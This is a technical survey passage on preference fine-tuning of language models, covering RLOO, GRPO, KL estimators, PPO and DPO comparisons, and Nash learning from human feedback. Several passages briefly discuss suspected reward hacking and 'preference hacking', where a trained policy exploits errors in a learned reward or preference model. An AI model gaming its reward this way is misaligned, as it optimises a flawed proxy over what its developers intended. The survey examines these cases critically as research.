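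If the four rewards were instead 3.01, 3.02, 3.03 and 3.06, RLOO's advantages would shrink a hundredfold, but GRPO's would not change. This invariance is useful when the scale of rewards differs between prompts. But with a learned reward, a gap of 0.01 is probably noise, and GRPO gives it as much weight as a gap of 1. With only two responses, GRPO ignores the size of the gap, and every pair gets advantages of +1 and −1 (or ±0.71 under the other convention). *OR Else* (2026), which trained with two responses per prompt and a learned reward, skips tied pairs and sets a floor of 0.0001 under the standard deviation. This floor prevents division by nearly zero but barely reduces the amplification of small gaps.

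GRPO also divides each response's loss by its length. Each token in a bad response of 1,000 tokens is then penalized a tenth as much as each token in an equally bad response of 100 tokens, so training discourages long failures less. Several open-source versions of PPO had the same length bias. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies both of GRPO's divisions as sources of bias and removes them in a variant called Dr. GRPO. Dr. GRPO's advantages differ from RLOO's only by the factor k/(k − 1). *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls Dr. GRPO widely used.

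**REINFORCE++** (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) needs only one response per prompt. It subtracts the mean of the whole batch from each reward and divides by the batch's standard deviation. Hu, Liu and colleagues prove that GRPO's estimate is biased because a response's own reward affects the standard deviation that divides it, and show that this bias fades in a batch of a thousand or more. A second version first subtracts the mean for each prompt, as GRPO does, then divides by the batch's standard deviation.

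Hu and colleagues also object that GRPO rewards a response for beating other responses to the same prompt, not for being "globally good". This objection is weak for rewards learned from preference pairs, because those rewards aren't comparable across prompts. In the one-response version of REINFORCE++, every response to a high-scoring prompt, even a bad one, can get a positive advantage. This averages out over many samples but adds noise, which the second version of REINFORCE++ avoids.

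### GRPO's different KL penalty

RLOO and the one-response version of REINFORCE++ subtract the KL penalty from the reward. GRPO adds a separate term to the loss, computed for each token as

π_ref/π − log(π_ref/π) − 1

Researchers call this estimator k3. Its average over tokens sampled from the policy is the KL divergence, but *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that its gradient is not the gradient of the KL divergence. At a single token, the correct gradient multiplies ∇log π by log(π/π_ref), whereas k3 multiplies it by 1 − π_ref/π. For a token that is 100 times as likely as under the reference model, these multipliers are 4.6 and 0.99. For a token one-hundredth as likely, they are −4.6 and −99. GRPO's penalty therefore does little to restrain tokens that have become much more likely than under the reference model, while a rare sample of a token that has become much less likely can cause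 a very large update.

Another estimator, k2, is half the square of log(π/π_ref). According to *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), it gives the correct gradient when the samples come from the current policy. The simplest estimator, the plain log-ratio, works as part of the reward but not as a separate loss term, because its average gradient there is zero.

### The case for simplicity

Ahmadian and colleagues argued in 2024 that much of PPO addresses a problem that rarely arises when fine-tuning language models. PPO's value model and clipping protect against noisy, destructive updates, which are common when an agent starts from random weights. A fine-tuned language model starts with a much better policy. In their supervised Llama model, after the first token of a response, the most likely token at each step had about 60% of the probability, and the top 16 tokens, out of tens of thousands,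 had more than 90%.

Experiments tested PPO by changing or removing individual parts. The setting λ controls how much the advantages rely on the value model's predictions, and lowering it reduces variance but adds bias. Reward was highest at λ = 1, where variance is greatest and bias is least, and fell steadily as λ decreased. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it did no harm.

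They then compared complete methods in three settings. They trained Pythia-6.9B to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset, and trained both Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. GPT-4 compared the models' answers to 1,000 test prompts with the reference summaries or, for dialogue, with the dataset's chosen responses. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won.

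| | TL;DR, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four samples | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, two samples | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE, moving-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

Even REINFORCE with the running average of all past rewards as its baseline beat PPO in every setting. With 1,000 prompts, RLOO's ten-point lead over PPO on TL;DR is too large to be sampling error, but its two-point lead over DPO on the Llama dialogue task could be.

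But PPO lost on dialogue by a suspiciously large margin. The Llama model trained with PPO wrote answers averaging 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO and 104.4 for DPO, which suggests that the PPO run had gone wrong. Li and colleagues trained a Llama-2-7B model on the same dialogue data and found that PPO and ReMax performed similarly. With GPT-4 as the judge, the PPO model beat the supervised model in 78.3% of comparisons, and the ReMax model beat it in 81.4%. The two papers provide good evidence that a value model is unnecessary for this kind of training, but weaker evidence that PPO is much worse.

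Ahmadian and colleagues reported results for the checkpoint with the highest test reward, according to the reward model used in training. They used no human judges and left over-optimisation to future work. The win rates therefore don't show how far training can go with each method before quality declines.

ReMax's computational savings are easier to establish. It generates two responses per prompt instead of PPO's one, but trains only one model instead of two. On four 80-gigabyte GPUs, Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 33,000 samples in 1.8 hours with ReMax and 2.9 hours with PPO. PPO fitted into memory only when they moved part of its training state off the GPUs.

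### A newer comparison under a learned reward

Hu and colleagues compared the four methods on a supervised Llama-3-8B model, using 20,000 prompts and a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on about 700,000 preference pairs. These are the scores on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult chat prompts.

| | Responses per prompt | Score | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 4 | 46.8 | 860 |
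| REINFORCE++ | 1 | 46.7 | 832 |
| ReMax | 1, plus the greedy response | 45.1 | 805 |
| RLOO | 4 | 44.6 | 866 |

The best and worst results differ by only 2.2 points, and the table has no error bars, so it doesn't support a ranking. It does suggest that one response per prompt can be enough for general chat.

In this experiment, GRPO's reward and KL divergence both rose quickly, while REINFORCE++ gained reward with a much smaller rise in KL divergence. Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to normalising over the batch and suspect reward hacking in GRPO. But the two methods also used different KL penalties and different numbers of responses, either of which could explain it. GRPO's benchmark score was no lower, so there is no direct support for the suspicion of reward hacking.

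Hu and colleagues also cite ScaleRL, a 16,000 GPU-hour study of reasoning tasks, which found batch normalisation "slightly superior" to normalising by prompt. Reasoning tasks often have verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer, so the result may not carry over to a learned reward.

### Choosing the settings

For a learned reward, RLOO with four responses per prompt is a sensible default. It doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, so it preserves the size of the reward gaps and avoids the problems that division can cause. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) also uses RLOO for alignment tasks and GRPO for reasoning. The choice between them matters less than their names suggest. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide, recommends starting with GRPO and switching to Dr. GRPO's normalisation if responses keep getting longer.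 It describes the effect of moving to RLOO as "slightly cleaner, not different in kind".

**Samples per prompt.** If the rewards for a prompt have variance σ², an RLOO advantage computed from k responses has variance σ² · k/(k − 1). This is 2σ² with two responses, 1.33σ² with four and 1.14σ² with eight. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the first few responses, and extra ones use compute that could go to new prompts. In Ahmadian and colleagues' experiments, going from two responses to four raised the average win rate across the three settings only from 61.3% to 61.9%. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per prompt, which makes more sense for hard problems where most attempts fail.

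Ahmadian and colleagues set β, the weight of the KL penalty, to 0.03 for summaries and 0.10 for dialogue, and *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04. These values are not interchangeable, because the scale of the rewards affects the relative strength of the penalty in RLOO but not in GRPO, which rescales the rewards before applying the penalty. The KL divergence that a run reaches is a better guide to the penalty's effect than β is.

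**Batch size and learning rate.** Large batches reduce the gradient noise that remains after subtracting the baseline. For Pythia, Ahmadian and colleagues collected 512 samples at a time and split them into two updates of 256, for 600 steps on TL;DR and 393 on dialogue. For Llama they used batches of 2,048. *DeepSeekMath* used batches of 1,024. Both papers used a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶. How long a run keeps improving also depends on the reward model, which becomes less reliable as the policy's responses move away from the reward model's training data.

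The REINFORCE gradient assumes that the samples come from the current policy. This assumption fails when a run makes several updates on one batch, or when separate machines generate responses with an older copy of the policy. The standard correction multiplies each token's contribution to the gradient by the ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated it. PPO and GRPO clip this ratio separately for each token. A ratio for the whole response would vary much more. For example, if each of 200 tokens becomes 1% more likely, the response becomes 7.3 times as likely.

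When each fresh batch is used for only one update, as in *DeepSeekMath*, every ratio is 1 and clipping does nothing. Ahmadian and colleagues made two updates per batch and could still leave clipping out. Clipping becomes worthwhile when a run reuses each batch many times or when the machines generating samples use a policy well behind the one being trained. Old samples also bias the gradient of a KL penalty in the loss, even with the k2 estimator.

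## Training towards a Nash equilibrium of a preference model

DPO and policy-gradient methods both score every response, either with a separate reward model or through the policy's own probabilities. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) instead trained a pairwise preference model and looked for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Such a policy is a Nash equilibrium of a game between two policies, in which the one whose response is preferred wins.

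### What a single score leaves out

Scores can't represent majority preferences that form a loop, called a Condorcet cycle, as in the earlier example of three groups of raters. Replacing Bradley–Terry with another formula doesn't help, because no three scores can put A above B, B above C and C above A. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that if there are no ties and no cycles, some set of scores matches every majority preference.

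Munos and colleagues give an example with three responses and three types of people. Type 1 always prefers y2 to y1, type 2 always prefers y1 to y3, and type 3 always prefers y3 to y2. Each type is indifferent about the other pairs. Type 1 makes up 1/3 − ε of the population, and the other two types make up 1/3 + ε/2 each. At ε = 0.1, the shares are 23.3%, 38.3% and 38.3%. Given a choice between y2 and y1, all of type 1 and half of everyone else choose y2, so y2 wins 61.7% of the time. The table gives each response's win rate against the others.

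| | Against y1 | Against y2 | Against y3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 50% | 38.3% | 69.2% | 52.5% |
| y2 | 61.7% | 50% | 30.8% | 47.5% |
| y3 | 30.8% | 69.2% | 50% | 50% |

A reward model trained on equal numbers of comparisons for each pair scores y1 highest, because y1 has the highest average win rate. The fitted scores are about 0.1 for y1, 0 for y3 and −0.1 for y2. A policy that maximises only this reward always writes y1, although 61.7% of people prefer y2 to y1. If ε were slightly negative, the policy would always write y2 instead.

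The equilibrium mixes the three responses so that each wins exactly half the time against the mixture. Response y1 loses to y2 by 11.7 points and beats y3 by 19.2 points, so for y1 to break even, y2 must be about 1.64 times as common as y3. The same calculation for y2 shows that y1 must also be 1.64 times as common as y3. The probabilities are therefore 0.383 for y1, 0.383 for y2 and 0.233 for y3, and they change only gradually as ε changes.

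This comparison is slightly unfair to reward models because it leaves out the KL penalty. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that writes all three responses equally often, reward training would give y1 a probability of about 66%, y3 24% and y2 9%. The policy no longer collapses onto y1, but it gives the least probability to y2, the only response that beats y1.

The reward model's scores also depend on which pairs the labellers saw. Munos and colleagues proved that a fitted Bradley–Terry model reproduces each response's average win rate against the distribution that supplied the pairs. If 45% of the responses in the data are y1, 45% are y2 and 10% are y3, the average win rate is 53.3% for y2 and 46.7% for y1. The reward model therefore ranks y2 first and y1 last, the reverse of its earlier ranking, even though the labellers' preferences are the same. An ideal preference model would give the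 same answers with either mix of responses because it learns each pair separately, but a real one is still less reliable on pairs unlike those in its training data.

A policy can have a higher average reward than another and still lose to it more often than not, even when Bradley–Terry holds exactly. In another example from Munos and colleagues, three responses have scores of 0, 2.20 and 0.69, and a constraint forces the policy to write the first response twice as often as the second. Mixing those two gives an average reward of 0.73, compared with 0.69 for always writing the third. But the third response beats the mixture 50.5% of the time, because the second response's very high score raises the mixture's average reward by more than it raises its chance of winning.

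### The max–min objective

The win rate of one policy against another is the average over the responses they write:

P(π ≻ π′) = E[P(y ≻ y′)], with y sampled from π and y′ from π′

Nash learning looks for the policy with the best worst case:

max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′)

The inner minimum is each candidate policy's win rate against its strongest opponent. No candidate can guarantee a win rate above 1/2, because the opponent could be a copy of it. By von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem, some policy guarantees 1/2.

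This reasoning depends on the preference model being antisymmetric, meaning that P(y ≻ y′) and P(y′ ≻ y) add up to 1. Shi, Liu and colleagues point out in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) that several preference models in use, including the one in Munos and colleagues' experiments, don't guarantee this. A language model asked to choose between two texts may favour whichever comes first. Asking it in both orders and averaging the answers restores antisymmetry but doubles the number of queries.

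The KL-regularised version charges both policies for moving away from the reference model:

P_τ(π ≻ π′) = P(π ≻ π′) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref)

The opponent's penalty has a plus sign because the policy gains whatever the opponent loses. Munos and colleagues proved that this game has exactly one equilibrium. Without the penalty, there can be several equilibria, for example when two responses tie.

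Against a fixed opponent, this is the penalised objective from the start of this report, with the win rate in place of the reward and τ in place of β. The exact solution therefore has the same form. At the equilibrium the opponent is the policy itself, which gives

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(P(y ≻ π*)/τ) / Z

Because π* appears on both sides of its equation, an algorithm has to approach it step by step. But we can already bound its distance from the reference model. With penalties included, π* scores at least 1/2 against the reference model, so P(π* ≻ π_ref) − τ · KL(π* ‖ π_ref) ≥ 1/2. A win rate cannot exceed 1, so the KL divergence is at most 1/(2τ), which is 5 nats at τ = 0.1 and 50 nats at τ = 0.01.

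### Nash-MD, step by step

Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, is a form of mirror descent, a family of optimisation methods that here uses the KL divergence to limit the size of each step. With a learning rate η, one iteration has three steps:

1. Mix the current policy π_t with the reference model: mix(y) is proportional to π_t(y)^(1−ητ) · π_ref(y)^(ητ). This geometric mixture averages log-probabilities.
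2. Compare every response with responses from the mixture to get its win rate, P(y ≻ mix).
3. Update the policy by making π_{t+1}(y) proportional to mix(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ mix)).

The next table shows this applied to the population above, with τ = 0.1 and a reference model that writes the three responses 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. The learning rate follows the schedule in Munos and colleagues' proof, η = 2/(τ(t + 2)), which gives 10 in the first iteration and 6.7 in the second. In the first iteration the policy, the mixture and the reference model are identical, and the three responses win 48%, 55% and 44% of comparisons against it.

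| | y1 | y2 | y3 | KL(π* ‖ π) in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% | 0.048 |
| After one iteration | 48.0% | 46.7% | 5.3% | 0.019 |
| After two iterations | 46.2% | 47.8% | 6.1% | 0.013 |
| Equilibrium | 45.7% | 44.1% | 10.2% | 0 |

The share of y3 falls at first because y3 usually loses to y1, the most likely response under the reference model. The share recovers as y2, which y3 usually beats, becomes more common.

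Munos and colleagues proved that after T iterations

KL(π* ‖ π_T) ≤ 8 / (τ²(T + 1))

This bound guarantees a KL divergence below 1 nat after 800 steps at τ = 0.1 and after 80,000 steps at τ = 0.01. Halving τ quadruples the number of steps, so a weaker penalty gives the policy more freedom to win comparisons but requires much longer training for the same guarantee.

However, the bound can be extremely loose. In the example, it is 267 nats after two iterations, when the true value is 0.013 nats, and it doesn't fall below the starting limit of 5 nats until about step 160. So the bound shows that the method converges, but it is a poor guide to how long a run needs to be.

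The proof also shows why the learning rate has to fall. Each iteration removes a fraction ητ of the remaining KL divergence but can add up to 2η². With a constant learning rate, these two amounts balance when the divergence is 2η/τ, and the guarantee stops improving.

The bound applies to the final policy. Many older methods for solving games guarantee convergence only for the average of all past policies, and storing that many copies of a language model would be impractical. Ordinary mirror descent, which compares responses with ones from the current policy instead of the mixture, can circle around the equilibrium. But the proof for Nash-MD assumes exact win rates for all responses and a policy that can change each response's probability separately, and neither is possible with a language model.

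### The version for language models

For language models, Munos and colleagues replaced the exact update with a policy gradient. For each prompt, the policy writes a response y, an opponent writes y′, and the preference model compares them. The update direction is

∇log π(y) · [P(y ≻ y′) − 1/2 − τ · log(π(y)/π_ref(y))]

This is REINFORCE with the win probability as the reward. The baseline is 1/2, the policy's average win rate against itself, so there is no value model to train. If people can judge responses during training, their verdicts (1 for a win, 0 for a loss) can replace the preference model's probability.

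The opponent is again a geometric mixture of the policy and the reference model, with weight m on the reference model. At m = 0 the policy plays against itself, and at m = 1 it always plays against the reference model. In the exact algorithm this weight equals ητ, but here developers choose m separately from τ.

Sampling from a mixture over whole responses would require summing over every possible response. Munos and colleagues therefore mix one token at a time. At each position, they average the two models' log-probabilities with weights 1 − m and m, rescale the result and sample the next token. The resulting distribution differs somewhat from the one in the proof, and they left the difference for future work. Generating the opponent's response this way also requires running both models, unless m is 0 or 1.

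### The summarisation experiment

Munos and colleagues tested the method on the TL;DR summarisation task. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, because the models were small and no people judged the results. The preference model and the reward model were T5X models with 3 billion parameters each, trained on the same 92,820 comparisons. The policies were smaller T5X models, trained for 10,000 steps. The baseline was a policy trained on the reward model with a regularised policy gradient. To compare two policies, PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, judged 2,000 pairs of their summaries.

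| Policy | Wins against starting model | Wins against reward-model baseline | Wins against self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-model baseline | 99.0% | | 51.1% |
| Self-play, m = 0 | 98.3% | 48.9% | |
| m = 0.125 | 98.2% | 59.8% | 59.2% |
| m = 0.25 | 98.9% | 51.9% | 50.4% |
| m = 0.375 | 98.7% | 56.1% | 54.5% |
| m = 0.5 | 98.5% | 50.1% | 49.9% |
| m = 0.625 | 98.2% | 43.6% | 45.1% |
| m = 0.75 | 96.5% | 28.4% | 31.0% |
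| Starting model as opponent, m = 1 | 94.3% | 14.8% | 21.1% |

The best policy, with m = 0.125, beat the reward-model baseline in 59.8% of comparisons. Self-play won 48.9%, which is within sampling error (up to 2.3 points) of a tie. High values of m clearly did worse, but the best value is less certain, because the win rate drops to 51.9% at m = 0.25 and then rises to 56.1% at 0.375. m itself seems unlikely to cause this dip, so chance differences between runs may account for several points.

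The policy trained only to beat the starting model did so in 94.3% of comparisons, but it won just 14.8% against the baseline, a stronger opponent. Win rates against the starting model barely distinguish the policies, since they all fall between 94% and 99%, while win rates against the baseline range from 15% to 60%. Anyone choosing between trained policies should therefore also compare them with one another.

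Munos and colleagues suspect "preference hacking", meaning that this policy exploited the preference model's judgements against one particular opponent. But such a policy should have done well under the preference model used in training. Under that preference model, and with the KL penalty included, its win rate against the starting model was 93.3%, compared with 98.1% for self-play. This was the lowest of all the trained policies, even though it was exactly the quantity this policy was trained to maximise. A more likely explanation is that the opponent was too easy, since comparisons give little information about which responses are best when almost every response wins.

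Munos and colleagues warn that the results for Nash learning and the reward-model baseline are not directly comparable, because the two methods learned from different models. The preference model matched human preferences on about 78% of test pairs and the reward model on about 76%, so some of Nash learning's advantage may have come from the preference model's higher accuracy. The penalties also differed, at τ = 0.008 for Nash learning and 0.05 for the baseline, and they apply to quantities on different scales. The researchers used the same settings for all the Nash variants instead of tuning each one. They presented the experiment as a demonstration that the method works on a language model, and the results don't support a stronger conclusion.

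### Online IPO, SPO, SPPO and INPO

Later methods still treat training as a game but change how the policy learns from it. Online IPO applies the IPO loss from the section on DPO to fresh pairs sampled from the current policy. The policy therefore trains against itself, whereas IPO on a fixed dataset raises the policy's win rate against whatever produced the data.

Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, show that online IPO and self-play policy gradients make the same update to each sampled pair, apart from a constant factor and clipping. The update is

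(p − 1/2 − τ · h) · [∇log π(y) − ∇log π(y′)]

where p is 1 if y wins and 0 if it loses, and h is the change in the log-odds of y against y′ since the reference model. If y always wins, the update reaches zero at h = 1/(2τ), which is IPO's target. RLOO's update for two responses has the same form, with half the gap in reward where this one has p − 1/2. A developer who already has working code for either method can therefore try self-play with few changes.

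Self-play preference optimisation (SPO) is also a policy-gradient approach. The policy generates several responses to a prompt, the preference model compares each with the others, and each response's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. Unlike a reward model's score, this reward depends on the current policy, so a response that wins most of its comparisons early in training may earn only an average reward later.

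SPPO has a nearly identical full name, self-play preference optimization for language model alignment, but it works in rounds and uses regression. At the start of each round, the current policy π_t writes several responses per prompt, and the preference model estimates their win rates. Training then fits the new policy so that

log(π(y)/π_t(y)) ≈ η · (P(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2)

This is close to Nash-MD's update with τ = 0. It has no mixture and no pull towards the original reference model, and the constant 1/2 replaces the exact rescaling.

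Iterative Nash policy optimisation (INPO) also works in rounds but keeps the pull towards the reference model. Its loss compares two responses and uses the winner, the previous round's policy and the reference model to set a target for their log-odds. The normalising constant cancels, as in DPO, so INPO needs only the winner of each pair, whereas SPPO needs an estimated win rate for each response.

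Tiapkin and colleagues' own method, Nash Prox, adds a penalty for moving away from a running average of recent policies, which steadies self-play.

### Whose preferences the equilibrium represents

Munos and colleagues argue that the mixture in their example is more aligned with the diversity of human preferences than a policy that always gives the same response. The mixture does include something for every type, but the shares don't match the sizes of the groups. Type 1 is 23.3% of the population and favours y2, which gets 38.3% of the probability, while Type 3 is 38.3% of the population and favours y3, which gets only 23.3%. In a three-way cycle, the share of a response depends on how one-sided the preference is between the other two. Each person also receives a random draw from the mixture, which may not be the response their type prefers.

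Without a KL penalty, the equilibrium policy often produces the same response every time. It does this when a majority prefers one response, called a Condorcet winner, to each of the others. Liu and colleagues proved that, if there are no ties, the policy mixes responses only when there is no Condorcet winner. With two responses, a 51% majority for one is enough to make the policy never produce the other.

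The equilibrium policy can still always write the same response when preferences contain a cycle. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, three responses form a cycle, but a fourth beats them with 53%, 52% and 51% of the vote, so the equilibrium policy always writes the fourth. Even when the equilibrium mixes responses, it can leave out one that belongs to the cycle. In another example, four responses form a cycle, and the equilibrium gives a third of the probability to each of three and none to the fourth, although two thirds of people prefer the fourth to one of the other three.

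How often a Condorcet winner exists is therefore important. Liu and colleagues model each labeller's ranking as random and give every response a weight λ that affects how likely it is to rank highly. They proved that a Condorcet winner becomes less likely as the number of responses grows. With three labellers, the probability falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of responses. They conclude that Nash learning will usually preserve diversity.

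This is weaker support for diversity than it appears. In the same model, a random labeller ranks y1 above y2 with probability λ1/(λ1 + λ2), which is the Bradley–Terry model with scores of log λ. In a large population with unequal weights, there are therefore no cycles, and the response with the largest weight beats all the others. The cycles in the theorem arise from chance disagreements within a small panel. A preference model trained on many people's judgements estimates the probabilities for the whole population, so the theorem doesn't show that such a model will contain many cycles. The model's own errors may also create cycles, and the equilibrium would then mix responses for reasons unrelated to what people want.

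Liu and colleagues also ran a simulation that doesn't depend on a small panel. They randomly drew the proportions of people holding each of the six possible rankings of three responses. About 6% of these populations had a cycle.

When a Condorcet winner exists, the equilibrium policy follows the majority, sometimes at the expense of a compromise. Liu and colleagues describe five labellers. Two rank the responses y1, y2, y3 from best to worst, and three rank them y3, y1, y2. Response y3 beats each alternative by three votes to two, so the equilibrium policy always produces it. A reward model scores y1 highest, as it wins 70% of its comparisons, against 60% for y3. Liu and colleagues consider y3 the better outcome because a majority prefers it to every alternative. But two of the five labellers rank y3 last and none ranks y1 last, so y1 is the better choice if the aim is to give everyone an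 acceptable answer.

Shi and colleagues examined a stricter standard called preference matching. If 51% of people prefer one of two responses, the policy should write it 51% of the time. For more than two responses under Bradley–Terry, each response's probability should be proportional to exp(r(y)). The equilibrium fails this test because Bradley–Terry always has a Condorcet winner unless the top scores tie, and the equilibrium policy always writes that winner. Shi and colleagues proved that replacing the win probability with another smooth function of the pairwise preference cannot always make the target policy the only equilibrium. Their proof requires the same function to work for any number of responses. They found a payoff that works if it can depend on that number, but for a language model the number is enormous and unknown.

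If β = 1 and the reference model gives every response equal probability, the exact solution of the penalised reward objective is proportional to exp(r(y)), the distribution required for preference matching. Real reference models are far from uniform, so matching preferences in practice needs a different penalty.

Shi and colleagues did find the equilibrium robust in another respect. The preference model can identify a Condorcet winner as long as it puts each of that response's pairwise comparisons on the correct side of 50%. A model that predicts 90% when the true figure is 51% still leads to the same winner. But this also means that the equilibrium doesn't account for the size of the minority.

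The results of both papers leave out the KL penalty, which softens the collapse in practice. If the reference model writes two responses equally often, the regularised equilibrium favours the one that wins with probability p by odds of exp((p − 1/2)/τ). At τ = 0.1, a response preferred by a 60% majority gets 73% of the probability. At τ = 0.008, the value in the summarisation experiment, a 51% majority gets 78%, and a 60% majority gets odds of about 270,000 to 1. When one response beats all the others, the extent to which the equilibrium preserves minority preferences therefore depends on τ and the reference model.

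## Choosing between fixed pairs and fresh samples

Given two responses to a prompt, DPO, RLOO and self-play all raise the probability of one and lower that of the other, and their formulas differ mainly in the size of the change. In practice, the source of the responses often matters more. A developer can train on a fixed set of pairs, on fresh samples that a reward model scores, or on fresh samples that a preference model compares with an opponent's responses.

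### What each option costs

| | Fixed pairs | Fresh samples with scores | Fresh samples with an opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical methods | DPO, IPO | RLOO, GRPO | Nash-MD, online IPO |
| Models in memory | Policy and reference model | Policy, reference model and reward model | Policy, reference model and preference model |
| Sampled during training | Nothing | One or more responses per prompt | Two or more responses per prompt |
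| Labelled | Each pair, once, before training | Pairs for the reward model, which then scores every new response | Pairs for the preference model, which then compares new responses |
| Suits | Small budgets and good existing pairs | A reliable reward model and plenty of compute | Judges that can only compare, or preferences that form cycles |

Training a model with 16-bit weights and the usual Adam optimiser takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, while a frozen model takes about 2. If every model has 8 billion parameters, DPO needs roughly 144 gigabytes, or 128 if the developer computes the reference model's log-probabilities in advance. RLOO and Nash learning each need about 160 gigabytes, and PPO needs about 288 because it also trains a value model. These figures exclude memory for the text being processed. Online methods often keep a separate copy of the policy for generating responses,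 which adds 16 gigabytes.

Generating text can take far more time and compute than updating the model. In a representative reinforcement-learning run for *Olmo 3*, each step took about 1,000 seconds, of which training took 125. *Olmo 3* estimates that generation used about five times as much compute as training for the 32-billion-parameter model, and 14 times as much for the 7-billion-parameter one. These reasoning models averaged more than 10,000 tokens per response, so the ratio should be lower for short chat answers.

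Judging takes more compute when responses are compared with an opponent. A reward model scores 16 responses in 16 passes, but comparing every pair takes 120 passes, or 240 if the preference model evaluates each pair in both orders. Comparing each response with only one or two others takes fewer passes but gives noisier win rates.

### The same labels, offline and online

Fresh samples have an obvious advantage when the reward is exact, as in a game with a score. The advantage is less obvious when preferences are learned, because a preference model contains no human judgement beyond the pairs it was trained on. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) tests whether fresh samples help anyway.

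An 11-billion-parameter preference model, trained on human comparisons, relabelled the original pairs, and its preferences were treated as the true ones. In the offline runs, a 770-million-parameter policy learned directly from these pairs through the IPO loss. In the online runs, a proxy preference model of the same size learned from the same pairs, then labelled new pairs that the policy generated during training, and the policy learned from those through the same loss. The 11-billion-parameter model then compared each policy's responses to 2,048 prompts with those of a fixed, strong opponent.

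Online training uses more compute, so Tang and colleagues compared policies at equal KL divergence from the starting model. Their four datasets covered summaries, helpful dialogue, harmless dialogue and Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two chatbots' answers. With both online and offline training, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Online training reached a higher peak on all four datasets and generally did better at the same KL divergence. The difference in peaks was larger for summaries and helpful dialogue than for the other two.

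Tuning is unlikely to explain the result, because the offline runs covered several learning rates, penalties and training lengths, while the online runs used a single configuration. Tang and colleagues tested five other explanations.

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training sees more varied responses | Train offline on all the pairs from an online run, in random order | Little improvement, except on Chatbot Arena |
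| The fixed responses are too poor | Train offline on pairs written by a finished online policy | Only slightly better than the starting model |
| The policy ranks responses less accurately than a preference model does | Compare each policy's ranking accuracy with its win rate | The policy was less accurate, but accuracy hardly predicted win rate |
| Losses that push two responses apart don't suit offline data | Use supervised training on each pair's winner instead | The gap remained, except on Chatbot Arena |
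| The policy is too small | Train policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters | The gap narrowed slowly |

The random-order test is the most informative because it changes only when the policy sees each pair. Replaying the online pairs in their original order reproduces the online run. Light shuffling did not hurt performance, but heavy shuffling greatly reduced it. A pair seems to be most useful while the policy is still likely to write responses like those in it.

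But variety may still explain part of the gap. With supervised training on the winners, the shuffled pairs worked about as well as online training. With the IPO loss, they also came closer to online performance on two of three tasks with larger policies. Variety may explain more of the gap in current models, which are much larger than those in the experiment.

Tang and colleagues also tried different sources for the fixed pairs. Pairs with at least one response from the starting model worked best, and a wider quality gap between the two responses did not help by itself. This seems to conflict with delta learning, which relies on a wide gap between responses from two other models. A possible explanation is that Olmo 3 had already been trained to imitate reasoning traces from QwQ-32B, a close relative of the Qwen model that wrote its chosen responses. Those responses may therefore have been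 closer to Olmo 3's own output than another model's responses would usually be.

### DPO against a well-tuned PPO

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) compared whole methods on dialogue and programming. They also tested iterative DPO, which repeats DPO on new responses from the model. They used versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters for dialogue and versions of Code Llama with 34 billion for programming.

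| | Dialogue: score from a separate reward model | Safety dataset: safe responses | Safety dataset: helpfulness | APPS, introductory problems solved | CodeContests problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 0.532 | 52.1% | −2.12 | 38.6% | 15.2% |
| DPO | 0.611 | 95.8% | −2.86 | | 0% |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 99.9% | −2.96 | 34.2% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 0.718 | 99.5% | +1.69 | 44.4% | 22.4% |

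PPO's lead depended on careful tuning. With batches of 64, PPO reduced the share of introductory APPS problems solved from 38.6% to 18.0%. Normalising the advantages brought it back to 38.1%, and larger batches raised it to 42.3%. Letting the reference model slowly follow the policy raised it further, to 44.4%. DPO also depends heavily on its settings, and Mahadik and colleagues found a 295-point Elo spread between them. Comparisons of PPO and DPO therefore partly measure how well the researchers tuned each method.

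The programming results are weak evidence about preference training, because the rewards came from test cases and were nearly always correct. PPO's advantage could be smaller with a learned reward, because PPO can exploit its errors. In dialogue, where the reward was learned, GPT-4 preferred PPO in 36% of comparisons with iterative DPO and preferred iterative DPO in 28%.

DPO's score of zero on CodeContests is also atypical of DPO on code. Xu and colleagues trained on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, and after one pass the model wrote meaningless fragments. But in *Olmo 3*, one pass of DPO over fixed pairs raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, from 75.8 to 81.9. The zero probably came from the pairs or settings that Xu and colleagues used.

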